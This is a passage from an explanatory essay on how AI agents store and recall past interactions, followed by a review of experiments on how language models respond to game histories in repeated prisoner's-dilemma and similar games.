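The storage behind a transcript can impose a shorter limit. OpenAI saves each response for 30 days by default, so a response from 1 March expires on 31 March, the day before the next meeting. Its conversation objects, which developers can use for longer exchanges, have no 30-day limit. OpenAI also charges for the earlier text in a chain of responses each time the model rereads it. This gives developers a financial reason to shorten an agent's memory, much like the small cost per state in Hernández and Solan's model.

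Some software shortens transcripts by rule. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears old tool results, the data that outside programs returned to the agent, before the conversation reaches the model. This suits a coding agent that has finished with the files it read. But if the purchasing agent had looked up the delivery date with a tool, the same setting could remove the evidence of the delay and leave the supplier's promise in the transcript.

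Compaction instead replaces the older part of a transcript with a summary that a model writes. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can keep the latest exchanges word for word and write their own summary prompt if the default drops something a later turn needs. OpenAI returns its summary in an encrypted form that people are not meant to read, so the purchasing firm couldn't check whether the summary mentioned the late delivery.

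Repeated compaction gives an agent finite memory, because each new summary depends only on the previous one and on what has happened since. An event may survive many rewrites or disappear at the first, depending on what the model selects as relevant. Standard prompts focus the summary on the task. The prompt from OpenAI's coding tool Codex, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), calls for progress, decisions, constraints, user preferences, next steps and any data needed to continue. An Anthropic prompt in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) calls for the state, next steps and learnings. Neither calls for a record of how other parties have behaved. A summary could satisfy either prompt by recording only that the March order had arrived, and the agent in April would then have no reason to withhold payment.

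*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries of real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work, and about what to leave alone, far more often than descriptions of what to build. Yet in tests of models with million-token context windows (a token is a word or part of one), task scores barely changed when the researchers forced compaction at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Developers who check only whether the agent finishes its tasks could therefore miss the loss. A purchasing agent might lose an instruction such as "Pay this supplier on delivery until June" in the same way, though evidence from coding may not carry over exactly to purchasing.

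### Notes and searchable conversations

An agent can also keep its own notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that Claude, the company's model, can create, edit and delete across sessions. Claude requests these operations, and the developer's application carries them out on storage the developer controls. When a developer turns the tool on, Anthropic adds an instruction telling Claude to look at the directory before doing anything else. In one of the documentation's examples, a user asks Claude to remember that a customer prefers follow-ups by email. An agent could record a supplier's conduct in the same way.

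The purchasing agent needs only one line: "March order 14 days late; pay on delivery in April and May." It can shorten this to "pay on delivery in May" after the April meeting and delete it after the May meeting. Because the note records how much of the punishment remains, the agent no longer needs the March transcript, but it loses anything it didn't write down, such as the supplier's explanation. Anthropic also advises developers to delete files that haven't been opened for a long time, which would tend to erase notes about the suppliers a firm deals with least often.

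A searchable store keeps the conversations themselves. Software finds passages that match a query and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The store may hold the agent's whole history, but the agent's action can depend only on what the search returns. This doesn't fit the standard definitions of recall well, because the agent may recover a meeting from years ago for one decision and nothing for the next. In the example, a search for the terms agreed in March would find the promise, but a search for late deliveries would find nothing unless a later conversation had mentioned the delay.

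### Logs, shared workspaces and weights

Providers and developers keep logs of what their agents do. OpenAI's customers, for instance, can inspect saved responses in a dashboard. The purchasing agent can't use a log entry to retaliate unless software copies the entry into its prompt, but a manager who reads the log can tell the agent to pay on delivery.

Logs can also outlast the memory the agent uses. According to *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google can keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers have read them, even if the user deletes them, though it disconnects these chats from the user's account.

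A shared workspace lets one agent respond to what happened to another. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a public-beta service that runs agents for developers and lets several agents use the same memory store. A developer might make a company-wide store read-only while letting agents write to stores for individual users. An audit log records which agent and session each memory came from.

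Such a store works like a public record for the agents that have access to it, but outsiders can't consult it. A second agent at the firm that buys packaging from the same supplier could also refuse to pay in advance, even though it wasn't at the March meeting. One late delivery would then cost the supplier advance payments from both agents. If the second agent had read-only access, it could act on the March delay but couldn't report any late deliveries it received itself.

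Training can carry information from past conversations into a model's weights. Google trains its models on chats if the user has left the "Keep Activity" setting on, and OpenAI may do the same with chats from personal accounts if the equivalent setting is on. Training on many late deliveries might make a model more suspicious, but the change would affect every copy of the model, possibly including the one the supplier's agent runs on. A model that demanded payment on delivery from all suppliers would give none of them a reason to be punctual.

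### Memory in the main assistants

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all offer memory across conversations. The table shows how the companies' documentation described these features in late 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Controls vary by plan, region and workspace; the newest version starts off in regulated workspaces | On for individual plans; varies for organisations | On at its UK launch |
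| Sources | Past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail | Topics that Claude saves during chats and cloud tasks; search of past chats on paid plans | Past chats and saved instructions; connected Google apps for eligible users |
| Scope | The user's account, or a single project | The user's account, with a separate memory for each project | The user's account |
| After the user deletes a chat | A separately saved memory remains | Memories made from the chat remain | Gemini stops using that chat, though the same information may remain elsewhere |

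Claude's defaults have recently moved towards more memory. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory starts on for members of most organisations created since 31 October 2026, while members of older ones have to turn it on. Google describes Gemini's default in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. The features users get can differ from the documentation. Google limits Gemini's editable memory summary to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports finding it on a free account in another country.

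Retention settings can determine how far back an agent can recall. Gemini deletes saved activity after 18 months by default, so someone who used it for a monthly negotiation would have about 18 rounds of past chats. Users can shorten the period to three months, extend it to 36 or keep everything. Google tells users who want to remove something Gemini learned from a connected app to delete every chat that contains it and also disconnect the app, since either source could supply it again.

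All these features organise memory around the user, whom the company can recognise by login. A counterpart appears only as part of what the user has discussed. Claude can remember people in a user's work and life, and could presumably save that a particular supplier was late. To apply that memory in April, it would have to recognise the supplier from a name, an email address or a reference number in the new conversation. A bank account number would be harder for the supplier to change unnoticed, but Claude's memory feature never saves financial account numbers, even if the user asks.

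Developers can identify a counterpart more directly by keeping a separate folder of notes for each supplier or by labeling stored conversations. OpenAI lets them attach up to 16 labels to a conversation, and one could be the supplier's number in the firm's purchasing system. The label is only as reliable as the firm's check before assigning it, because a supplier that can return under a new name and number can leave its record behind.

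### From a stored event to a response

For the purchasing agent to retaliate in April, its system must have stored a record of the late delivery, and must retrieve it at the right time and match it to the supplier's agent. The agent must then use the record in deciding how to pay. If any step fails, the result is the same as if the agent had no memory.

Retrieval has improved but remains unreliable. ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Keeping a complete record doesn't necessarily help. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* also tested agents whose software saved the full transcript to a file before each compaction, and these agents did not consistently outperform those that had only the summary.

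An incomplete record can mislead an agent that doesn't notice what is missing. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested this in the game Battleship, with a memory that had lost the model's record of its own shots. It identifies the danger that a model will keep firing confidently without warning that it can't tell which squares it has already tried. A purchasing agent in the same position would pay in advance without checking the warehouse's system.

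*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a correct record in the prompt may not change the agent's decision. The purchasing agent might read about the delay and still pay in advance because the supplier's agent apologises. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of whether memory makes agents too agreeable, found that 61 to 62 per cent of errors across three memory systems came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. When a memory conflicted with other evidence, about 74 per cent of A-Mem's errors came after successful retrieval, while about 96 per cent of LightMem's came from failed retrieval. These tasks did not involve punishing a counterpart, so the percentages may not apply to the purchasing agent. The results still show that counting stored or retrieved records would overstate how often an agent acts on them.

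The payoffs from the slot game show how reliable the whole sequence must be. The supplier gains 1 from a late delivery and loses 1 for each month of punishment. Suppose the purchasing agent carries out the full two-month punishment with probability r and otherwise overlooks the delay. Being late is unprofitable if r(δ + δ²) ≥ 1, which at δ = 0.9 requires r of about 0.58. If storing, retrieving, identifying and acting each succeed 90 per cent of the time, independently of one another, r is about 0.66 and the threat deters late delivery. At 85 per cent each, r falls to about 0.52 and the supplier gains by being late.

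### Copies of the same model

Copies of a model have the same weights but may have separate records. If ten firms run the same model with separate stores, a supplier that cheats one of them can start afresh with the other nine. The supplier in effect faces a single player when ten agents in one firm share a store and act on it.

One person's assistant can likewise behave like several players. When Claude works in a project, it can use that project's memory and the user's general memory, but not the memory of another project. If a supplier broke a promise about one factory's order, Claude might therefore have no record of it when working in the project for a second factory. Anthropic's Cowork feature, which carries out longer tasks, uses memory when it runs in the cloud but not when it runs on the user's computer. If the purchasing agent relied on this memory, its response in April could depend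 on where the user had started the task.

Records can also outlast the model that wrote them. Claude users can import memories from other companies' assistants through an experimental feature, and a developer can connect an existing directory of notes to a newer model. If the firm replaced its model in mid-April, the new model could read the line about the supplier's March order and, if it interpreted the note as the old model did, require payment on delivery in May.

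## How language models respond to the history they are shown

Experimenters test whether language models act on records of past dealings by having them play repeated games, mostly the prisoner's dilemma, with the earlier rounds written into the prompt. Most models cooperate more after their partner has cooperated. The strength of this response varies widely between models and prompts, and it is easy to mismeasure because a model's next move may also depend on its own previous move.

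### Measuring reciprocity

Experimenters usually start by measuring four memory-one probabilities, which are how often the model cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round. If the model cooperated in 45 of the 50 rounds that followed mutual cooperation, p(CC) is 0.9. The model's own action is written first, so p(CD) is its chance of cooperating after it cooperated and its partner defected, and p(DC) is its chance of cooperating after it defected and its partner cooperated.

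*Reciprocity* is the effect of the partner's last move when the model's own last move stays the same. *Persistence* is the effect of the model's own last move when the partner's stays the same. Each is an average of two comparisons:

reciprocity = ½ [p(CC) − p(CD)] + ½ [p(DC) − p(DD)]

persistence = ½ [p(CC) − p(DC)] + ½ [p(CD) − p(DD)].

Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. The memory-one version of grim trigger, which cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round, scores 0.5 on both. Win-stay, lose-shift scores 0 on both, although it reacts to its partner in every round. It repeats its last move if its partner cooperated and switches if its partner defected, so the partner's effect on it after it has cooperated cancels out the opposite effect after it has defected.

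The difference p(CD) − p(DC) mixes reciprocity with persistence, because CD and DC differ in both players' moves. It equals persistence minus reciprocity for any four probabilities, since p(CC) and p(DD) cancel when the reciprocity formula is subtracted from the persistence formula. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers frequently mistake this difference for a measure of reciprocity. Suppose a model has p(CC) = 0.9, p(CD) = 0.6, p(DC) = 0.4 and p(DD) = 0.1. It cooperates more often after its partner has exploited it than after it has exploited its partner, as if it were rewarding defection. Yet its reciprocity is 0.3, because a partner's cooperation raises its chance of cooperating by 0.3 whichever move the model made itself. Its persistence is 0.5, so the difference is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

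### Models playing against copies of themselves

Han and colleagues had five commercial models each play ten-round games against a copy of itself, in five languages and with ten payoff scales, for a total of 10,000 games. The prompt used the traditional prisoner's dilemma story of two suspects under interrogation and included the number of rounds and all earlier moves. The paper first appeared in January 2026 as *More at Stake*, and the revised version includes a model dated March 2026.

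| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | p(CD) − p(DC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Persistence was larger than reciprocity in every model, though only slightly for Claude. Qwen's reciprocity was negative, meaning it cooperated slightly less after its partner had cooperated. A sixth model, which Han and colleagues report in an appendix because its provider labelled it a preview, also had negative reciprocity.

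Part of this persistence probably comes from the design, because each agent's prompt also contained the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and the estimates pool agents of both kinds. Qwen did the opposite of what this line suggested, cooperating in 7 per cent of rounds when the prompt called it cooperative and 80 per cent when it called it selfish, perhaps because a cooperative suspect in an interrogation story is one who talks to the police. If Qwen had ignored the history and chosen at random at these two rates, an agent that had just cooperated would probably be a "selfish" one, and so would probably cooperate again. The pooled data would then show a persistence of about 0.54 even though no move influenced the next.

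The same calculation gives about 0.05 for Claude, which is as large as the whole gap between its persistence and its reciprocity. For GPT, Gemini and Grok, the instructions could account for at most roughly a quarter of the gap. The finding that models follow their own last move more than their partner's is therefore fairly secure for those three, doubtful for Claude, and overstated for Qwen.

### Asking for one move at a time

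Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided the pooling problem by writing the history themselves. Their prompt described the game with neutral labels, stated what both players had done in the previous round, and asked for the next move. They ran each of the four versions of the prompt 50 times per model. The table gives the resulting probabilities for four of the five models, along with the reciprocity and persistence calculated from them.

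| Model | p(CC) | p(CD) | p(DC) | p(DD) | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.58 | −0.14 |

The fifth model, GPT-5, fell between Claude and win-stay, lose-shift. Here no model's persistence exceeded its reciprocity, and two models had negative persistence. Claude, for instance, went back to cooperating after exploiting its partner and defected only after its partner had exploited it.

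The two experiments used different models and measured different things, so their results aren't directly comparable. Pal and colleagues chose the previous moves, so those moves couldn't be correlated with anything else about the agent. In Han and colleagues' games, the models produced the moves, and each prompt contained up to nine earlier rounds that could also affect the next choice. A model that is still punishing a defection from round 2 will defect in rounds 7 and 8 whatever its partner does in between, and the formulas will count this as persistence. High persistence can therefore mean either that a model ignores its partner or that it is still punishing an earlier defection.

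Short games also make it hard to tell which strategy a model is following. If both players cooperate for ten rounds, their moves fit unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift equally well. Han and colleagues used a classifier to label each player's sequence of moves with the closest of four standard strategies. About 95 per cent of the sequences it labelled tit-for-tat did not fit any of the four exactly.

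### From GPT-4 to newer models

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (first posted in May 2023, published in 2025) describes the best-known early experiments. Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models in games that the models were told would last ten rounds. GPT-4 never cooperated again with an opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round. The result held when the researchers renamed or reordered the options, changed the cover story or replaced points with dollars, though using coins sometimes led to slightly more cooperation.

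Permanent defection was also the highest-scoring response, since this opponent would go on cooperating whatever GPT-4 did. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds when told in the prompt that the opponent would defect once and then cooperate. When told instead that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began to cooperate again after the opponent's defection.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, found more forgiving behaviour in some models of the same period. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated as long as the opponent defected less than 30 per cent of the time. Llama 3 mostly defected unless the opponent always cooperated. Fontana and colleagues also quizzed the models on the rules, past moves and running scores, and most accuracy rates were between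 80 and 100 per cent. Misreading the record is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of retaliation.

Random opponents help in measuring reciprocity because the partner's last move does not depend on the model's own. But they also give the model no reason to reciprocate, since they behave the same way whatever it does, like the stateless counterparts discussed earlier. The model was prompted to earn as many points as possible in the long run, so the best strategy was to defect in every round. Llama 3 came closest to doing this.

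In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) tested language models against a wider range of opponents, in a tournament with 240 classical strategies. Games lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. The models matched or outperformed the best classical strategies, such as tit-for-tat. Singh and colleagues describe the models as nice (they open by cooperating), provocable (they defect after a defection) and generous (they sometimes forgive a defection).

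The main text gives no figures for these traits and does not name the models. The measure of retaliation counts how often a player defects immediately after its opponent does, so a player that always defects gets the highest possible score. Only a comparison with how often the player defects after its opponent cooperates could show that it was retaliating.

The tournament's findings on adaptation are harder to use because the text and the results table disagree. In one test, the opponent switched strategy mid-game. According to the table, the models took 3.7 rounds to recover and people took 5.4, but the introduction describes the models as slower. The text also reports more cooperation from people than from the models after the switch, but the table shows 62 per cent for people and 67 per cent for the models. The comparison would be weak even without these contradictions, because it included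 only ten people. Still, the models evidently changed their play within a few rounds of a switch.

Newer models differ from each other more than the early ones did. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 standard games, showing them the full history and the number of rounds. In the cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 63 and 0.4 per cent. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, barely responded to its partner's conduct, cooperating about 2 per cent of the time after cooperation and 1 per cent after defection.

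These figures average over the model's own last move, so a model that tends to repeat its moves can look reciprocal. If its partner plays tit-for-tat, the partner's last move copies the model's move from the round before, and a model that repeats itself will seem to match its partner. The most capable models in Affonso's study also played only one game for each combination of game and opponent, but a gap of 88 percentage points, as in Claude Opus 4.6, is too large to attribute to sampling error.

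Llama 3.3 70B behaved differently in two of these experiments. Affonso found that it cooperated 14 per cent of the time after a partner's cooperation and 22 per cent after a defection. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, the same model cooperated at least 98 per cent of the time after cooperation and at most 56 per cent after defection. Averaging over the model's own moves can't explain the difference, because no weighted average of Pal and colleagues' figures would make cooperation more frequent after defection than after cooperation. Affonso's prompts announced the last round, contained the whole history and covered several games besides the prisoner's dilemma, and any of these differences could be responsible. A claim that Llama 3.3 reciprocates therefore has to specify the prompt.

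### Models that write the whole strategy

An experimenter can ask a model for a complete strategy instead of a move in each round. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du, Leibo and Luck (2025) prompted models to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, then simulated populations in which the more successful strategies spread. Which attitude did best depended partly on which model wrote the strategies.

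A written strategy removes much of the measurement problem. Anyone can run it on every possible history, including those that never arise in ordinary play, and see whether it would punish a defection. How the model handles a long transcript no longer matters either, because it is never given one. The same is true of the language models that wrote pricing rules for Hillenbrand and colleagues. But a model that writes tit-for-tat when asked for a strategy may not play tit-for-tat when asked for a move, so these results are weak evidence of how an assistant would behave when deciding each case as it comes up.

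### Reasoning, copying or recognition

A model that cooperates after its partner does may have worked out that cooperating increases its score. It may also be continuing a pattern in its prompt, since training has made it good at predicting how a text continues. Or it may have recognised the prisoner's dilemma, which is discussed at length in its training data, and be playing a strategy recommended there. All three lead to the same moves in an ordinary game against a cooperative partner.

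Copying is the easiest explanation to test. After mutual defection, a model that copied either player's last move would defect. In Pal and colleagues' trials of this case, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated in all 50, Llama in 28 and Gemini in 21. Another test is to change the rest of the prompt but keep the record the same. GPT-4 responded differently to the same defection when the prompt included a statement that partners make mistakes. GPT-5 readily returned to cooperation when it gave up little by cooperating, but came close to always defecting when it gave up a lot.

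The last round of a game of known length is a third test. After nine rounds of mostly cooperative play, a model that simply copies earlier moves would keep cooperating. In Affonso's experiment, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at least 54 per cent of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-5 likewise defected only in the last round of Pal and colleagues' ten-round games. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, which could reflect copying, a cooperative disposition or a failure to consider that no punishment could follow.

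Copying may still matter more in long transcripts than in the trials after mutual defection, which showed the model only one earlier round. It would help explain the high persistence of Gemini and Grok in Han and colleagues' ten-round games. But a model can also repeat a move without copying it from the transcript. In a game where two players do best by taking turns at getting their preferred option, GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time. When Akata and colleagues gradually changed the payoffs so that GPT-4 should prefer the other option, it switched to repeating that one. GPT-4 could also correctly predict its partner's alternation from the history from round 5 onward, but it began to alternate itself only when the prompt asked it to make a prediction before choosing.

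Strategic reasoning does not easily explain some other results. Multiplying all payoffs by the same number leaves the incentives unchanged, but Han and colleagues found that every model changed how often it cooperated. Grok's rate ranged from 27 to 91 per cent across the payoff scales, and most of that variation was already present in the first round, when there was no history to respond to. A model that reasons strategically should also take into account how likely the game is to continue. Pal and colleagues varied the chance of the game ending after each round from 1 to 50 per cent. Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less in some situations as that chance rose, but Claude used the same strategy throughout.

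The hardest possibility to rule out is that the model recognises the game. Singh and colleagues named the game in their prompt, and Han and colleagues told its traditional story. Other papers disguise it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the two actions blue and yellow, and *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) withholds both the game's name and the opponent's strategy. A model may still recognise a disguised game from its payoffs. Pal and colleagues' main experiment used 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same payoffs as Axelrod's tournaments. Models can also recognise the general type of situation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) quotes a Llama 4 model that brought up tit-for-tat unprompted while reasoning about another game, the traveller's dilemma.

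*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 played the same game differently under different cover stories. A model could do this even if it recognised the game under every story, because it might treat friends and rival states differently.

Pal and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether models reason or recall published strategies. They described the last two rounds to the models instead of only the last one, and researchers have published much less about strategies that use two rounds. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced "partner" strategies, which no opponent can profitably exploit. Gemini and Llama had produced them with one round of history but no longer did, so familiarity with textbook strategies may explain some of their earlier success. Defections in the final round of a game could also come from either reasoning or recall, because defecting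 then is standard textbook advice. Separating the two would require games whose solutions are not in the training data, and Affonso's 38 games are all well known.

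## What happens as the visible history grows longer

Pal and colleagues gave their models one or two earlier rounds to respond to. An assistant that deals with the same supplier every week will soon have a much longer record, and its developer must decide how much of that record to put in the prompt. Longer records have often stopped language models from cooperating in experiments, although in theory they cannot stop patient players from doing so.

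### Up to 80 visible rounds

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds. They tested seven open models, all released by 2025, and ran each combination of model, game and history length three times. The prompt contained the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. They instructed the model to reason in writing and maximise its long-run total, and told it that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round.

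One of the four games was a prisoner's dilemma with the slot game's payoffs multiplied by 100. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim 2 to 5 points and both receive the lower claim, but whoever claimed less gains 2 extra and the other loses 2. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to put a point into a pool that grows by half and is then split equally. In the trust game, each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, but one player can earn 20 by defecting against a cooperator.

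Grim trigger with one round of recall sustains full cooperation if the discount factor is at least 0.25 in the traveller's dilemma, 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and public goods game, and 0.625 in the trust game. The 99 per cent chance of continuing is well above all these thresholds, so full cooperation was an equilibrium in every game at every history length from one round to 80.

The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in two of the games.

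| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, 0 rounds visible | 2 rounds | 80 rounds | Trust game, 0 rounds visible | 2 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.7 | 100 | 100 | 1.4 | 51.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 92.1 | 20.6 | 2.9 | 28.7 | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 3.4 | 92.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.0 | 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 50.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.4 | 100 | 100 | 1.6 | 45.0 | 2.2 |
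| Mistral 7B | 81.7 | 96.9 | 85.3 | 14.5 | 37.8 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 37.2 | 100 | 100 | 5.3 | 98.0 | 98.3 |

With no visible history, the agents almost always defected in the trust game, as the theory predicts for stateless, self-interested players, but many cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. They may have been disposed to cooperate, or they may have been influenced by the prompt, which told them, falsely in this case, that the other player would see each action in later rounds. The rates also depended heavily on whether the models reasoned in writing. When they gave only an action, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with no history was between 87 and 100 per cent. Gemma's rate was 99.9 per cent, up from 2.7 per cent with written reasoning.

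A single visible round raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to at least 99 per cent in every model. Results varied more in the other games. In the trust game, Llama 3.3 rose from 0.2 per cent with no history to 100 per cent with one round, whereas Gemma stayed near zero until two rounds were visible.

Liu and colleagues found that longer records reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other 10, it stayed at 95 per cent or more across the longer histories. In 15 of the 18, cooperation fell by more than 20 points between two visible rounds and 80, though some falls were small, such as Mistral's 3-point fall in the trust game. The decline could start early, as with GPT-OSS-20B, whose cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma had already dropped to 36 per cent with five rounds visible. CoopEval, a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language models,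 found little difference between short windows of different lengths.

Model size did not reliably protect against the decline, since GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, had the steepest fall in the trust game. The perfect scores in the prisoner's dilemma are weak evidence that the models who earned them are forgiving, because those models hardly ever defected and a longer record gave them almost nothing to retaliate against.

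### Tests of the cause

To look for an explanation, Liu and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "mutual benefit", and terms about risk or past patterns, such as "exploit" and "consistently". With 80 rounds visible, forward-looking terms made up 50 per cent of these terms where cooperation lasted and 34 per cent where it declined. In a separate count, GPT-OSS-20B used 57 per cent fewer cooperative words with 80 rounds visible than with two, while its use of defensive words fell slightly. The models seem to have become less focused on cooperation rather than more suspicious.

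These counts show only a correlation, because a model that has settled on defecting has less reason to write about mutual benefit. Counting single words can also mislead. For example, Llama 4 Scout argued that cooperation should continue because both players had "consistently" made the highest claim, but the count treats "consistently" as a sign of following the past.

As a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in that game rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent. It also rose in three games not in the training data: from 85 to 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, 35 to 100 in the trust game and 17 to 96 in the traveller's dilemma. The model had not simply learned to repeat the label for contributing, because that label stands for the lowest claim in the traveller's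 dilemma.

A modest amount of training can therefore override the decline, at least in one small model. It is less clear that learning to look ahead caused the improvement. The researchers selected examples for their reasoning, regardless of the action chosen, but 98 per cent of the forward-looking examples ended in cooperation. Training on them may just have made Mistral more cooperative in general. Training a comparison model on equally cooperative examples with a different style of reasoning would help to settle this. The trained model also played only copies of itself, so its near-perfect scores don't show whether it would still punish a partner that cheated.

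Another experiment paired agents that saw two rounds of history with agents that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the longer record cooperated 10 to 28 percentage points less than its partner in all five models tested. Both agents played in the same game, so differences between games can't explain the gap. Their roles might explain it, because the trust game's payoffs differ between the two players and the agent with the shorter record was always player 1.

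Results were more mixed in the public goods game, which treats all players alike. When one agent with a two-round record joined two with 80-round records, it contributed much more often than they did in GPT-OSS-20B (38 against 5 per cent) and Mistral (71 against 49 per cent). The gap was 5 percentage points in Gemma and about zero in the two Llama models. Groups of Llama 4 Scout contributed more when they mixed long and short records (about 90 per cent) than when every agent saw two rounds (83 per cent). The paper's account of one long-memory agent spreading distrust through a group fits GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral but not Scout.

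Three runs per condition are also too few for precise estimates. When all three players saw 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B contributed 5 per cent of the time in the main experiment and 21 per cent in this one, where the standard deviation was 22 percentage points.

### Replacing the record with invented cooperation

A long prompt might confuse a model regardless of its content. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the trust-game prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table compares the cooperation rates, in per cent, with those for real records of 2 and 80 rounds.

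| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 |

This is the most convincing of the tests. Prompt length alone cannot explain the decline, because cooperation at least partly recovered at the same length. The table also shows, though the paper does not emphasise it, that every model cooperated more with the invented record than with two real rounds alone, so a long record of cooperation encouraged further cooperation. The effect faded as real rounds replaced invented ones. With 40 of each, Scout's cooperation rate was back to 12 per cent and Gemma's to 11.

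The test does not show whether the models inferred that their partners were trustworthy or merely copied the most common pattern in the prompt. Anyone who can edit an agent's record could exploit either tendency.

Finally, the researchers told the models to give an action without written reasoning. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation was higher than with reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, the same in seven and lower in four. Llama 3.3's cooperation rate in the trust game rose from 7 to 100 per cent. Liu and colleagues conclude that deliberation amplifies the decline in cooperation, and their text highlights the game with the largest gap for each model.

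Telling models not to reason did not always keep cooperation high. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still fell from 97 per cent with two rounds of history to 25 per cent with 80, though both GPT-OSS models are trained to reason before they answer, so the instruction may not have stopped them. In the public goods game, Gemma contributed 53 per cent of the time when it reasoned and never when it didn't. Removing the reasoning raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma even when there was no history, so part of its effect does not depend on memory.

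The results for three visible rounds look wrong, too. Without reasoning, Gemma contributed 79 per cent of the time with three rounds visible but never with two or five. Several other models' results at three rounds are also close to their results with reasoning, so those runs may have used the wrong prompt.

### Agents that can move away

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, found that even one remembered encounter could sharply reduce cooperation. They placed 100 agents running the commercial model Gemini 2.0 Flash on a two-dimensional plane. At each of 500 steps, each agent chose where to move and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with everyone nearby. Its prompt included between zero and three of its most recent encounters with each neighbour. In the main version, each agent also had scores for five personality traits,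 such as agreeableness.

| Remembered encounters per neighbour | Cooperation with assigned personalities | Cooperation without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 50.9% |

This seems to contradict the jump in cooperation that Liu and colleagues saw with one visible round, but the agents in the top row already had some history. Their prompts always listed each neighbour's current strategy, which reveals its latest move much as a posted price does. The first remembered encounter therefore added to an existing record, so the swarm experiment has no true zero-history condition.

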